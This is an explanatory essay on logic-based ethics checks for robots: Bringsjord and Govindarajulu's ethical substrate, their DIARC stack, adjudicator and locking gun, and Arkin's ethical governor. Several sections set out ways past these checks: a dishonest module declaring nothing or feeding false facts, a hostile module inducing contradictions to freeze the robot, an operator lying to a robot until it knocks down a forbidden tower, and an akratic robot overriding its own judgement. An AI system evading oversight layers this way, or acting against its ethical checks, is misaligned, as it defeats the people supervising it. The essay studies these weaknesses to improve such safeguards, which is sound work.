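The other option keeps the prohibition as Ob(¬illegal-act) and also puts the implications inside the obligation operator, so line 11 becomes Ob(sell-drug → illegal-act). Following the implications from COLT's obligation to take care of the patient's needs then gives Ob(illegal-act), which conflicts with Ob(¬illegal-act). This version uses what COLT actually declares, and the conflict follows without assuming that the robot obeys COLT.

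But GEN's facts must also go under the operator. The duty to take care of needs and the obligatory version of line 3 imply nothing about giving money unless the pool also contains Ob(needs-money), which literally means that the patient ought to need money. The same oddity appears in the Good Samaritan paradox, where "Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed" implies "Smith ought to have been robbed" in SDL.

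A designer could answer that the acceptable worlds are the best ones still open to the robot. Ob(needs-money) then means only that the robot can't change the patient's need. This reading is sensible, but it requires someone to separate the facts the robot can change from those it can't. If the robot is holding the wrong medicine and the software classifies that fact as unchangeable, the robot is then obliged to hold the wrong medicine.

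### Which premise to give up

If a contradiction appears while someone is installing a new module, the substrate can discard the module. Otherwise, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest repairing the pool. The substrate would isolate a minimal set of premises that produces the contradiction, then look for the fewest changes, such as additions or deletions, that would make the pool consistent. They compare this to methods for repairing inconsistent databases.

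Counting changes gives poor guidance in their own example. With the prohibition read as a fact, the contradiction depends on eight premises: the prohibition and lines 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Deleting any one of them blocks the derivation. The substrate could stop requiring the robot to meet every need, but it could also make a single change by deleting the fact that the patient is poor, the fact that selling the drug is illegal, or the prohibition on illegal acts. Discarding COLT would not block the derivation if line 1 stayed in the robot's knowledge base.

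The premises therefore need a priority order. A reasonable one would protect well-supported facts, since deleting a sentence about the law doesn't change the law, and would rank the robot's prohibitions above a module's obligations. Asimov's laws of robotics, which Bringsjord and colleagues quote, have a ranking of this kind. A robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the law against harming people.

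SDL can't express such an order. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch but must rush a choking child to hospital. Most people would say that the duty to the child overrides the promise. SDL rules out conflicts between duties, so it can't represent one duty overriding another. Programmers would have to add the ranking outside the logic or use a different formalism. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), for instance, treats norms as constraints that can be pre-empted.

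Even with a ranking, deletion is often too crude. If the substrate removed COLT's obligation, the robot might have no duty to look after a dying man. Narrowing the obligation to "take care of needs by legal means" would be better and could also count as one change, but a program would have to come up with that wording. The ban on illegal acts should not always take priority either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede in a footnote that forbidding all illegal acts "may not always be proper".

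The repair must then take effect inside the module. According to the chapter, this requires the inverse of the process that generated the module's logical description. A programmer might manage this by editing the rules if COLT follows a readable set of them, but if COLT is a neural network, deleting a sentence from its description doesn't change the network.

### Descriptions that don't match the module

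Govindarajulu and Bringsjord place no conditions on how a module works inside. It can use neural networks, or even throw darts at a wall, as long as it has the four lists. They answer the worry that such modules contain no logic by pointing to well-known formal results, which show that logic can represent any module an ordinary computer can run.

This is true, but it doesn't provide the list that the check needs. A complete logical description of a neural network would describe a vast number of additions and multiplications, without mentioning patients, money or drugs. Someone would have to write the readable version by observing what the network does. But as Bringsjord and colleagues pointed out in 2006, software can succeed in every trial and still misbehave later. They preferred proof for that reason, but a proof based on the four lists inherits any mistake in them.

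A dishonest maker can exploit this more directly with a module that declares no obligations and reports no facts. Such a module adds nothing to the pool, so it passes both tests at installation whatever it does afterwards. The substrate could still catch it when it requests an action. The chapter's formula tests only standing declarations, but an engineer could extend it by adding each requested action to the pool as a fact. A request labelled "sell-drug" would then produce a contradiction, but a request to roll to a certain address and hand over a packet would do so only if the pool also contained the information that this amounts to selling a drug.

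False or missing facts can hide a danger too. If GEN leaves out line 9, the robot might have another legal way to earn money, so the prover never derives sell-drug. A hostile module could also use the check to stop the robot. If it reports that a door is both open and closed, the pool becomes contradictory and no action can pass. The substrate could quarantine conflicting reports and record which module sent them, but it would then need a way to decide which modules to trust. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord offer no method for checking a module's description or its reports.

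Software that isn't designed to deceive can go wrong in the same way, because something has to turn camera images and motor commands into statements such as needs-money. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), shows how hard this is even if the ethical reasoning is perfect. He imagines a robot whose only rule is that it is unethical to knock down a soda-can tower that doesn't belong to its operator. When the operator tells it to knock down a red tower belonging to someone who isn't there, the robot refuses. The operator then steers it to face the tower and tells it to go straight, and the robot drives into the tower because no rule connects going straight with the tower's fall.

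A programmer can add that rule. The operator can then push over a neighbouring tower that topples into the red one, or send the robot at a tower with the red one hidden behind it. Each new ability, such as throwing or repainting, creates further cases. Even if the programmer could supply all the necessary rules, the robot may spend its time working out irrelevant consequences, which AI researchers call the frame problem. The problem is worse for an ethical substrate because it mostly receives motor commands.

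The operator can also lie. In Briggs's story, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and it believes him. Its designers make the next version trust its own sensors, so he says that the owner has given him the tower. They then build one that stops believing anyone who gives an unethical order, and it becomes useless to people who have merely forgotten which tower is which. Briggs suggests having the robot question the operator to find out whether he knows the rule, understands what his command would do, and still wants it done. But the robot would have to judge the operator's honesty from his answers, and Briggs doesn't claim to have solved that problem.

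### When someone has already done wrong

SDL also has trouble with duties that apply only after someone has failed in another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963, and Bringsjord and colleagues retell it with a surgeon named Jones:

1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery: Ob(s).
2. It ought to be that if Jones performs it, he tells the patient he will: Ob(s → t).
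3. If Jones doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he will: ¬s → Ob(¬t).
4. Jones doesn't perform it: ¬s.

All four statements could easily be true of a real hospital. But 1 and 2 yield Ob(t), while 3 and 4 yield Ob(¬t), and SDL rules out that combination. A care robot with these statements in its pool would therefore find a contradiction even though none of its modules had done anything wrong. If the substrate blocks every action until someone repairs the pool, the robot can't fetch another surgeon.

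Rewriting the statements in SDL doesn't help much. If statement 3 becomes Ob(¬s → ¬t), to match statement 2, the contradiction disappears. But statement 3 then follows from statement 1, so it no longer adds a separate instruction about what Jones should do after failing to operate. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports near-universal agreement that SDL can't represent such instructions faithfully, though logicians still disagree about what should replace it.

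Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call SDL problematic, mention Chisholm's paradox in a footnote, and use SDL only as a first approximation. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that other deontic logics could handle such cases and that they were trying to adapt and mechanise those logics. One common approach replaces Ob(p) with a two-place operator for "p is obligatory given q". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* also lists solutions that change the conditional, bring in agents and actions, or take account of time. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires the obligations that its rules produce to be consistent with the facts, and *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) also addresses the problem. An engineer has several logics to choose from, but the SNARK demonstration doesn't test any of them.

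### When the prover finds nothing

A program can always determine, given enough time, whether a finite list of SDL statements is contradictory. However, SDL is too simple for most robot ethics because it can't express general statements about agents and objects. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with the first part of Asimov's First Law. Its formal version must cover every robot, every human and every state that would injure that human, and require that the robot ought to see to it that the state doesn't come about. Expressing "for every" requires first-order logic. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) explains that their richer system, the deontic cognitive event calculus, includes all the standard first-order rules.

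In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every set of first-order statements, what follows from it. If a contradiction exists, a complete prover will eventually find it, but nobody can set a general limit on how long that takes. If there is none, the prover may run forever. So when the robot's prover has found nothing after two seconds, the pool may be consistent, or it may contain a contradiction that the prover would find after three more seconds.

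Bringsjord and colleagues describe a way to get a positive answer. A program called a model finder can prove that a conclusion doesn't follow by finding a situation in which all the premises are true but the conclusion is false. Applied to the pool, it would look for a situation in which every statement is true, and finding one would show that the pool contains no contradiction. This method also has limits. A robot's knowledge base might contain the statements that every moment has a later one, that no moment is later than itself, and that if one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. Only an infinite series of moments satisfies all three, so a program that searches finite situations will never find one.

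Bringsjord and colleagues reply to the concern about speed that a robot's ethical code, its background knowledge and the facts about its surroundings would total no more than about four million formulas. They cite work from 2004 in which computers reasoned over sets of about that size fast enough to be useful, and note that provers keep getting faster. That speed helps with routine questions but doesn't remove undecidability, because even a small set of formulas can keep a prover running for ever. They chose a decidable logic for their own hospital example.

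They also say that when the software reaches no verdict, the robot should suspend its behaviour while a team of people resolves the question. This fits their 2006 rule that a robot may perform only actions it can prove permissible. Under the 2015 test, if the prover stops without an answer, the action goes ahead unless the designers have added a rule for time-outs. But suspending the robot, like any default that blocks action, can do harm. In the 2006 example, two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit, and one of the two harmful actions that the ethical code must prevent is delaying a patient's pain medication. If the robot giving the medication suspends its behaviour while it waits for a human decision, it causes that delay.

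## What the proposal's authors built: robot demonstrations, an ethical operating system and a gun that locks

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu were trying out their ideas on robots before they published the ESR. An early demonstration concerned akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement. Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) begin *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* with a man called Jones, who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out and earnestly wants not to, but does it anyway in pleasant company. They think a poorly engineered robot could have a purely intellectual version of this weakness, and that a single lapse by a battlefield robot could affect millions of lives.

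### A robot that acts against its own judgement

The lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* reproduce the 2014 definition of akrasia. Suppose a hospital robot ought to bring a patient her painkillers at nine o'clock, and one of its modules gives it a desire to recharge its battery at nine. ("Desire" and "belief" are operators in the group's logic, and the robot needn't feel anything.) Recharging is akratic if eight conditions hold:

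1. The robot believes that it ought to deliver the painkillers at nine.
2. It desires to recharge at nine.
3. Recharging then rules out the delivery.
4. The robot knows this.
5. At nine, its desire to recharge overrides its belief about what it ought to do.
6. It recharges.
7. It does so because of the desire.
8. At some later time, it believes that it ought to have made the delivery.

The group call the fifth condition "humbling, pure and simple". When people give in, they usually feel a surge of emotion, which the group despair of capturing in logic. For a robot, the group treat overriding as purely mechanical, a matter of which signal prevails.

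The first and fourth conditions separate akrasia from ignorance. In the 2015 story, COLT concluded that making methamphetamine was right, so its robot was mistaken rather than akratic. An akratic robot already has the right answer, but that answer doesn't control its motors. An ethical substrate is well suited to this problem because, if the layer that holds the belief about the painkillers also has to approve every movement, it can reject the request to recharge. The eighth condition makes the definition narrower than a safety engineer would want, because it excludes a robot that skips the delivery without registering the lapse, even though the patient still misses the delivery.

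The 2014 paper models a robot as an unchangeable substrate with removable modules, as the ESR later would. It demonstrates akrasia with two real robots tempted to violate the principles of just war. A staged demonstration like this can show that the conditions can all hold at once in a running machine, but not how often akrasia would arise in robots not set up to exhibit it.

### Four levels of reasoning on call

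The group also designed an "ethical stack" for DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition), a software platform for robots. They worked on it with Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for it. DIARC calls on the stack when a situation seems ethically charged. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it, the problem then climbs as far as it needs to through four levels:

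1. **Fast, shallow checks.** This level follows the design of UIMA, the framework behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson. It stores information in formats that can't express much but are quick to process, and it decides whether the case needs deliberate ethical reasoning.
2. **Analogy.** The stack looks for a similar situation in which it has already made an ethical decision.
3. **The deontic cognitive event calculus.** If the analogy gives no confident answer, a slower program reasons in this logic, which covers knowledge, belief, intention and obligation as well as events in time.
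4. **The same calculus with conditional logic.** This level adds a better treatment of "if".

The fourth level exists because in ordinary logic "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example "If Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived". If Jones was not more empathetic, this sentence is automatically true in ordinary logic, and so is "If Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have died". A robot that has to compare what it did with what it might have done needs to tell these two apart.

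The design saves time because most of a hospital robot's movements don't need a proof. But the authors acknowledge that this selective use means it fails the ESR. They considered it satisfactory for military use in the near term, until someone gave them control at the level of the operating system.

A dangerous request can get through at several points. DIARC may not recognise the situation as ethically charged, as with Briggs's robot, whose operator merely tells it to go straight. If DIARC does call the stack, the shallow checks may dismiss the case. If they pass it on, a confident but misleading analogy can decide it before the stack reaches the calculus. By Anderson's first condition, whatever decides when to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so the quick, crude parts of this stack would need the most careful verification.

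The stack might still be useful in an ethical substrate, and its authors expect elements of it to carry over. An engineer could run the shallow checks on every request and save the slower levels for doubtful cases. That would provide complete mediation, though the crude checks would still determine which cases count as doubtful.

### One formula in the calculus

The 2015 demonstration wrote COLT's demand in standard deontic logic as Ob(take-care-of-needs). In the deontic cognitive event calculus it becomes:

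∀t : Moment  Ob(I∗, t, ⊤, happens(action(I∗, take-care-of-needs(patient)), t))

I∗ is the robot's term for itself, t is a moment, and ⊤ stands for a condition that is always true. The last part describes the robot taking care of its patient's needs at that moment, and "∀t : Moment" extends the duty to every moment. The formula roughly means "Always and under all conditions, I ought to take care of the needs of the patient I am looking after."

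The extra places in the formula help with some of the faults of the simpler logic. If a duty applies only in certain circumstances, those circumstances can replace ⊤. Chisholm's surgeon, for instance, could have a duty, conditional on his not performing the operation, not to promise it. The place for an agent records whose duty it is, so one agent's duty to enter the pharmacy need not clash with another's freedom to stay out, if the programmer treats the two modules as separate agents. I∗ lets the robot represent a duty as its own. A robot could know that the machine nearest bed six must fetch a nurse without knowing that it is that machine.

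The calculus also has rules that lead from duty to action. If a robot believes that a condition holds and that it ought to act under that condition, and the duty is real, one rule lets the prover conclude that the robot intends to act. Another rule lets the prover conclude from this intention that the robot perceives itself acting. Perceiving implies knowing, and whatever an agent knows is true, so the robot does act. Read literally, these rules guarantee that a robot with correct beliefs about its present duties carries them out, so it could never be akratic. An akratic robot must break the rules somewhere, for instance because a module sends motor commands that the ethical reasoning never produced. A proof in the calculus covers only robots that obey its rules, and engineers still have to make the machine obey them.

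The slides show such a proof in a demonstration by Atriya Sen, a researcher in the laboratory, in which a small humanoid robot called Nao dives to save a character called Bert. In the premises, the robot knows that not diving has a payoff below a certain threshold, that diving has a payoff above it, and that it has no obligation to dive. The prover derives that the dive is supererogatory, meaning good beyond the call of duty, that the robot intends it, and that it happens. Because the payoffs and the threshold are premises, the proof doesn't establish that saving Bert is worth a dive. Someone who changed those numbers could get a valid proof for a much worse action.

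### An operating system in four steps

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and three co-authors returned to the operating system in the 2018 chapter "Ethical Operating Systems". De Mol and Primiero (2018) describe two parts of the work in *Programming systems*, their introduction to the book containing the chapter. The first part is an attempt to connect reasoning in the group's ethical calculi with proof-based verification of an operating system. The second is an implementation of the analysis in a programming language, meant to show that it is feasible for a self-driving system. This goes beyond the logical demonstration of 2015, but showing that a design is feasible does not show that it would hold up against a hostile module or a thief.

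In 2021 Bringsjord and colleagues placed the ethical substrate within a larger plan called the Four Steps:

1. Choose an ethical theory, or several, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, and write it in a formal logic.
2. Automate the proofs about which actions are ethical. The group use their own theorem prover, ShadowProver.
3. Build this reasoning into the robot's operating system as an ethical substrate.
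4. Put the operating system into a physical robot.

They write that only an ethical substrate can guarantee that the chosen theories stay in force. The plan works with any theory that meets its formal requirements, so the value of the guarantee depends on which theories are chosen in the first step. A substrate that enforced a bad theory would also block any module from acting on a better one.

In the same paper, Bringsjord and colleagues report that their case study completed the first step of the plan and part of the second. The third step was incomplete, which also held up the fourth. They say that finishing the third would require no new research, only following the 2015 and 2018 chapters. That is hard to reconcile with the 2015 chapter, which left tampering and verification unsolved.

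They answer two objections to the whole approach more convincingly. One concerns emotion, which their 2015 logic left out. By 2021 they saw no good reason to deny that logic can represent the structure of emotions, even in machines that don't have any. If so, an ethics layer could take account of a patient's grief. The other objection is that a robot whose operating system fixes its ethics is an "ethical zombie", not a real moral agent. They reply that they want agents more precise than the average person, and they accept the label if it only means that the robots lack consciousness. The label hardly matters for an ethical substrate, because a check can stop a robot without being a moral agent.

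### Conflicting reports about a building

The case study in the 2021 paper concerns false information, which the 2015 check could not handle. A NATO squad has learned that terrorists may be using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians, and wants to know whether it may destroy the building. A program called the adjudicator has to weigh four conflicting reports.

The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle for actions that have both good and bad effects. Such an action is permissible if it meets these conditions:

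- The action isn't forbidden in itself.
- Its net benefit exceeds some positive amount, γ.
- The agent intends only the good effects.
- The agent doesn't intend any of the bad effects.
- The bad effects aren't a means to the good ones.

The case study tests only the condition about net benefit, which the group write as a sum:

Σ (from y = t+1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) for each state f the action starts − Σ μ(f, y) for each state f it ends ] > γ

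Here μ(f, y) is the value of a state f at time y, and H is the last moment that counts. If the strike kills someone, it ends the state in which that person is alive, and the formula subtracts the value of that state for every moment up to H. Someone has to choose H, and setting it too early leaves out slow harms, such as a town going without a building it might have reopened as a hospital.

The adjudicator rates the strength of its beliefs from 1 to 4. At level 1, it knows of at least one other agent that holds the belief. At level 2, holding the belief is more reasonable than withholding judgement, and at level 3 it is also more reasonable than believing the opposite. At level 4, every agent agrees. The table tracks the strength of its belief that the strike fails the test of net benefit.

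| Report | Verdict on the strike | Strength of belief that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | Fails | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports someone both inside and not inside | None | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Passes | 1 |
| The low-altitude drone, now repaired, sees two civilians with a car engine | Fails | 3 |

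The adjudicator concludes that the squad may not destroy the building. It handles the faulty drone better than the 2015 check, because it treats the contradiction as an abstention and continues reasoning.

Its method of weighing the other reports is weaker. Other things being equal, it ranks one claim as more reasonable than another if more agents believe it. But the formula requires only that for every agent on one side there be an agent on the other. Read literally, it lets a single believer match a hundred opponents, so a programmer would have to add that the agents pair off one to one. Even with that addition, the strengths in the table don't quite follow. After the second report, one machine has reported that the strike fails and one has abstained. The belief's strength should then be 3 if ties count in its favour and 1 if they don't, but the paper gives 2.

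Counting agents also hides a disagreement. The high-altitude drone reports an empty building and the repaired drone reports two civilians inside, yet both count as votes against the strike. If the adjudicator discarded the high-altitude drone's report, which the radar and the repaired drone both contradict, it would have one vote on each side, so the right answer in the story depends partly on a mistaken report.

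A related worry comes from Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's preferences always prevail. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that their adjudicator can be a "benevolent dictator", and that their machines send it claims backed by arguments instead of bare preferences. The first reply seems mistaken, because the dictator in the theorem is one of the voters, while the adjudicator is more like the method of counting votes. The second is better, but it requires the adjudicator to judge how good the arguments are, and in the case study the arguments' strengths come from how many machines agree.

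So the method offers some protection against an occasional faulty sensor but little against an attacker. Someone who controls two of three reporting machines could reverse the verdict, and if two drones share a programming error, the method would count their mistake as two separate reports. It also relies on other software to turn the sensor data into logical statements first. Bringsjord and colleagues admit they took liberties in assuming the machines could perceive so much, and wrote in 2021 that human-level perception in robots was nearly science fiction.

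ShadowProver took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds to process each report. That is fast enough for a squad deciding whether to destroy a building, but far too slow to check every motor command. The adjudicator also only advises the people who decide what to do, whereas an ethical substrate would have to enforce its verdict.

### A gun that locks

The group's other 2021 proposal, *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, does enforce its verdict, but on a person, with software that would lock a gun when firing it would be wrong. In it, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola retell the shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. In their version, the software has the information that the attacker's rifle is in his car, and it locks the rifle as soon as he tries to position it for use in the car park. Police officers then arrive with guns that have the same software, which lets them fire to save lives.

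They ran two simulations. In the first, ShadowProver proves that the attacker may not shoot, using the principle that killing an innocent person is wrong because it cuts off every future goal the victim has. The software then looks for an exception under the doctrine of double effect. It can't prove one, so the gun locks. In the second simulation, shooting the attacker would save four law enforcement officers. The software proves that the doctrine permits the shot, and the gun stays usable. On an Apple laptop with no special tuning, ShadowProver took less than a second to complete the proof in the first simulation and three seconds in the second.

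These times suit a demonstration but could be dangerous in a gunfight. If a gun stays locked until the software proves that firing is permissible, the officers wait three seconds. If it stays usable until the software proves that it must lock, the attacker has up to a second to fire. The software can start early, as it does in the El Paso story, but not when an officer turns a corner and meets an armed attacker. The designers also have to decide how long the software should search for an exception. A limit of one second would have locked the officers' gun in the second simulation.

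The proof depends on a formal definition of preventing someone from reaching a goal. A person x prevents y from reaching a goal by means of an action if:

1. x knows that y desires the goal and intends to reach it;
2. x knows that y intends an action that will achieve the goal unless x blocks it;
3. x knows that x's own action will block the goal;
4. x performs that action.

The rule in the simulations forbids preventing another person from reaching their goals, unless the doctrine of double effect allows it. Read literally, the definition is too narrow to cover a mass shooting. A man who fires into a crowd of strangers does not know what most of them intend to do that day, so he does not meet the first two conditions. The definition is also too broad for a general ethical substrate, because it covers a chess player who knows that her opponent wants to win, knows his plan, and makes the move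 that stops him. This problem would not arise for a gun, but a household robot with the same rule would need an exception before it could win a game.

In this paper, the doctrine also requires that, if there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act. The authors think this is an important part of how people normally use the doctrine. But it involves reasoning about what the agent would do in other circumstances, which is hard to compute, and they leave its formalisation for later. Their simulations therefore don't cover the doctrine as they state it.

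Several of the other conditions concern intentions. The authors say the software must be able to find out what the person holding the gun intends, but they don't explain how. An officer and an attacker may both point a gun at someone while shouting, and an attacker can lie. Sensors could show who is holding the gun and where it points, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the holder intends a death or only accepts one as a consequence of saving others.

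The authors prefer ethically correct software to software that merely enforces the law, partly because some countries' laws differ widely from the ethical theories the authors call standard and Western. A gun built this way could lock when the law allows its owner to shoot, or work when the law forbids it. Somebody would have to choose the ethics for every country in which the gun is sold, and the authors don't discuss who should. An officer whose gun locked would want to know why, and the group have also worked on explanations. The publication list of the RAIR Lab (2022), their laboratory at Rensselaer, includes a paper by Giancola and Bringsjord on explaining modal-logic proofs in ordinary language.

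### Hackers and outlaw manufacturers

The gun paper addresses the objection that hackers could simply discard the software. Its authors reply that they can bring machine ethics in weapons down to "an immutable hardware level", as they proposed for robots. They cite the 2015 and 2018 chapters in support and add that the challenge needs a longer discussion. However, the 2015 chapter puts its ethics in the operating system, which is software, and gives no hardware design.

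Making the ethics immutable would also preserve its mistakes. The extra condition of double effect still has no formal version, and ShadowProver was under continuous development in 2021. A manufacturer could never correct software fixed permanently in a chip, but leaving a way to update it would give hackers something to attack. The software also needs facts that change, such as who is nearby and what they are doing. Those facts can't be fixed in the chip, so an attacker could supply false ones without tampering with it.

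Even a chip that can't be altered could be bypassed. A conventional gun fires mechanically, so if the chip only controls a catch that blocks the trigger, a gunsmith can remove the catch. To meet the standard from the speed-limiter comparison, the gun would have to be unable to fire without the chip, perhaps because its cartridges are ignited electronically and only the chip can send the signal.

The authors consider manufacturers who never install the software. Their example is the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, whose perpetrators used rifles smuggled into France. They answer that other systems in a city full of sensors could notice armed men on their way to an attack and stop them, so the guarding software needn't be in the weapon. This gives up complete mediation, because the attackers would get through if no system recognised them in time. The city would also have to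 watch everyone else.

The paper ends with an easier case. Drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2017, and the authors say fairly simple software could shut down a car whose driver has a blood alcohol level above 0.08 per cent. The software can enforce that limit with one measurement and one comparison, without a theorem prover or knowledge of the driver's intentions.

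## Arkin's ethical governor for military robots

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed software that decides whether an armed robot may fire. He began the project in 2006 with money from the US Army Research Office, and he hoped to show that robots could ultimately behave more humanely in war than soldiers do. One reason for this hope, given in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), is that a robot can put civilians' lives above its own survival, so killing a civilian never has to be excused as self-defence.

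The best-known part of the design is the ethical governor, which occupies nearly the same position as an ethical substrate. It sits between the behavioural controller, which chooses the robot's next action, and the actuators, including the weapon release. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it as a "bolt-on component" and compare it to the governor James Watt used to keep the steam engine within safe bounds. If a proposed lethal action passes the governor's ethical check, it goes ahead. Otherwise the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or no action. It then notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the operator.

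### From sensor data to permission

The governor works in two stages. The first, evidential reasoning, turns sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into short logical statements, such as TargetDiscriminated, which means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The software posts these statements to a shared store called the blackboard and recomputes them whenever the controller proposes an action. The second stage, constraint application, tests the robot's rules against the statements on the blackboard.

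The rules are either prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a mission's orders about the use of force), or obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement. Each rule is a record with a description in plain language, a flag that shows whether the rule is active, and a logical formula. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the formula is:

TargetDiscriminated ∧ TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

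If the formula is true, the attack is forbidden. "Forbidden" is only a label on the record, so the governor avoids the difficulties that standard deontic logic has with violations. It only has to check whether a formula holds, without deriving a contradiction. Arkin and colleagues consider ordinary predicate logic sufficient because the laws of war are fairly explicit, and they suggest deontic logic for fields that need deeper reasoning, such as healthcare.

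The governor permits a shot only if it meets four conditions:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. Every active prohibition's formula is false.
3. At least one active obligation's formula is true.
4. Some combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position keeps the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the target's military importance.

Under the third condition, even a lawful shot is not allowed unless the mission's orders require it. Arkin and colleagues insist on this partly to make it easier to find out afterwards who was responsible.

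Missing information affects these conditions in different ways. If the robot can't tell what it is looking at, the first condition fails and the weapon stays locked. But the landmark formula is true only if the blackboard contains a statement that a landmark is nearby. If the robot's map leaves out a cemetery, the formula is false and the attack passes that test. A designer could instead require evidence that there is no landmark nearby, but then the robot couldn't fire wherever its map was incomplete.

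### A funeral and a convoy

One of the group's simulations follows a real event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a gathering of Taliban at a funeral. An unmanned aircraft flies a set route with authority to attack enemy troops, convoys and tanks inside designated kill zones. The decision then proceeds as follows:

1. The aircraft detects a group of enemy soldiers in a cemetery inside a kill zone and identifies them with confidence.
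2. The controller proposes an attack, as it does in these simulations for every enemy it identifies.
3. The evidential stage posts statements that the target is a group of soldiers, lies within the kill zone and is close to a cultural landmark.
4. The constraint stage retrieves the active rules and tests the prohibitions first. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the formula for that prohibition is true.
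5. The constraint stage sends a suppression signal to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the controller and the actuators, which stops the attack.
6. The planning software receives the reason for the refusal so that it can inform the human commander.

The governor doesn't reach the obligations or the question of proportion here, but it does in another simulation, where a convoy stops between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The rules of engagement require an attack on the convoy, and no prohibition rules it out altogether. The governor searches for a suitable weapon and release point, rejecting any that would damage the hospital or the flats. It chooses a release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

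The programmers had supplied hypothetical blast radii, the target's importance on a scale from one to five, and a table of how much harm to civilians each level of importance justifies. Nallur (2020) writes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportional. The simulation doesn't refute this claim, because the programmers had already made the hardest part of that judgement when they set out in their table how many civilian deaths attacking a convoy would justify.

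### Before the request and after the shot

The governor is one of four ethical components in Arkin's architecture. The second, ethical behavioural control, acts earlier, inside the controller. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin explains that each behaviour that might lead the robot to engage a target gets its own ethical constraints, so the proposed actions should already be acceptable when they reach the governor.

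The ethical adaptor acts after a weapon has been used. The robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted, and if the result is worse by more than a set margin, it adds to a running total called guilt. Arkin and colleagues make clear that this is just a number and that the robot needn't feel anything. The amount added is:

guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β is a weighted sum of friendly deaths, civilian deaths, civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance allows, and excess damage to civilian buildings, plus an adjustment for input from the operator. The guilt threshold θ is set for each robot before the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more important missions, so the same mistake produces less guilt in those missions.

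In the group's example, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb after estimating that no civilians will be harmed, but two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. With weights the group chose arbitrarily, and leaving out θ and the operator's adjustment, the guilt is 0.75 × (0 + 2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75. As guilt rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, beginning with the most destructive. At 100 it disables them all, but the robot can still do reconnaissance. Guilt can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

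The two deaths contribute only 2 of the 77 points inside the brackets. The other 75 come from how far the harm exceeded what the target's importance allowed. If the robot had predicted two civilian deaths and caused exactly two, its guilt would not have increased. The adaptor therefore makes a robot more cautious after a bad prediction, but it does not correct a policy that accepts too many civilian deaths.

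Before the mission, the responsibility advisor checks the operator's identity and training. It then presents the mission's obligations one at a time, each with relevant past cases, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor. Anyone who can change the rules at this stage can change what the governor permits without changing its code.

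### Only in simulation

In the project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) lists prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor, but none of ethical behavioural control. His group built them in MissionLab, its own software for planning robot missions. According to the Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, MissionLab can also run real robots, but the published demonstrations of the governor and the adaptor were simulations. They show that the components can work together when the facts they receive are correct, but not how often a real aircraft would mistake a wedding for a gathering of soldiers.

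The test of the advisor was also small. An experimenter posing as an inexperienced user tried to start two missions, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues were still studying whether such advice makes operators more likely to obey the laws of war. An operator in a hurry might tick every box without reading the text.

Arkin told Weng that the system was a proof of concept not intended for field use, though he hoped others would take up its core ideas. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Defense Department planned to use it.

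### How the governor fares against a rogue module

The simulations include a crude kind of rogue module, a controller that requests permission to attack every enemy it identifies. The governor stops the attack on the funeral because the controller's request has to pass through it. But the controller only makes bad requests, and doesn't falsify the map, change the rules or send commands to the weapon by another route.

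The governor's complete mediation also covers only lethal force. If a military robot had the COLT module from the 2015 story, the governor would not check the module's plan to sell drugs. A module could also kill someone by driving a heavy vehicle into them, and the governor would intervene only if its designers had classed that movement as lethal.

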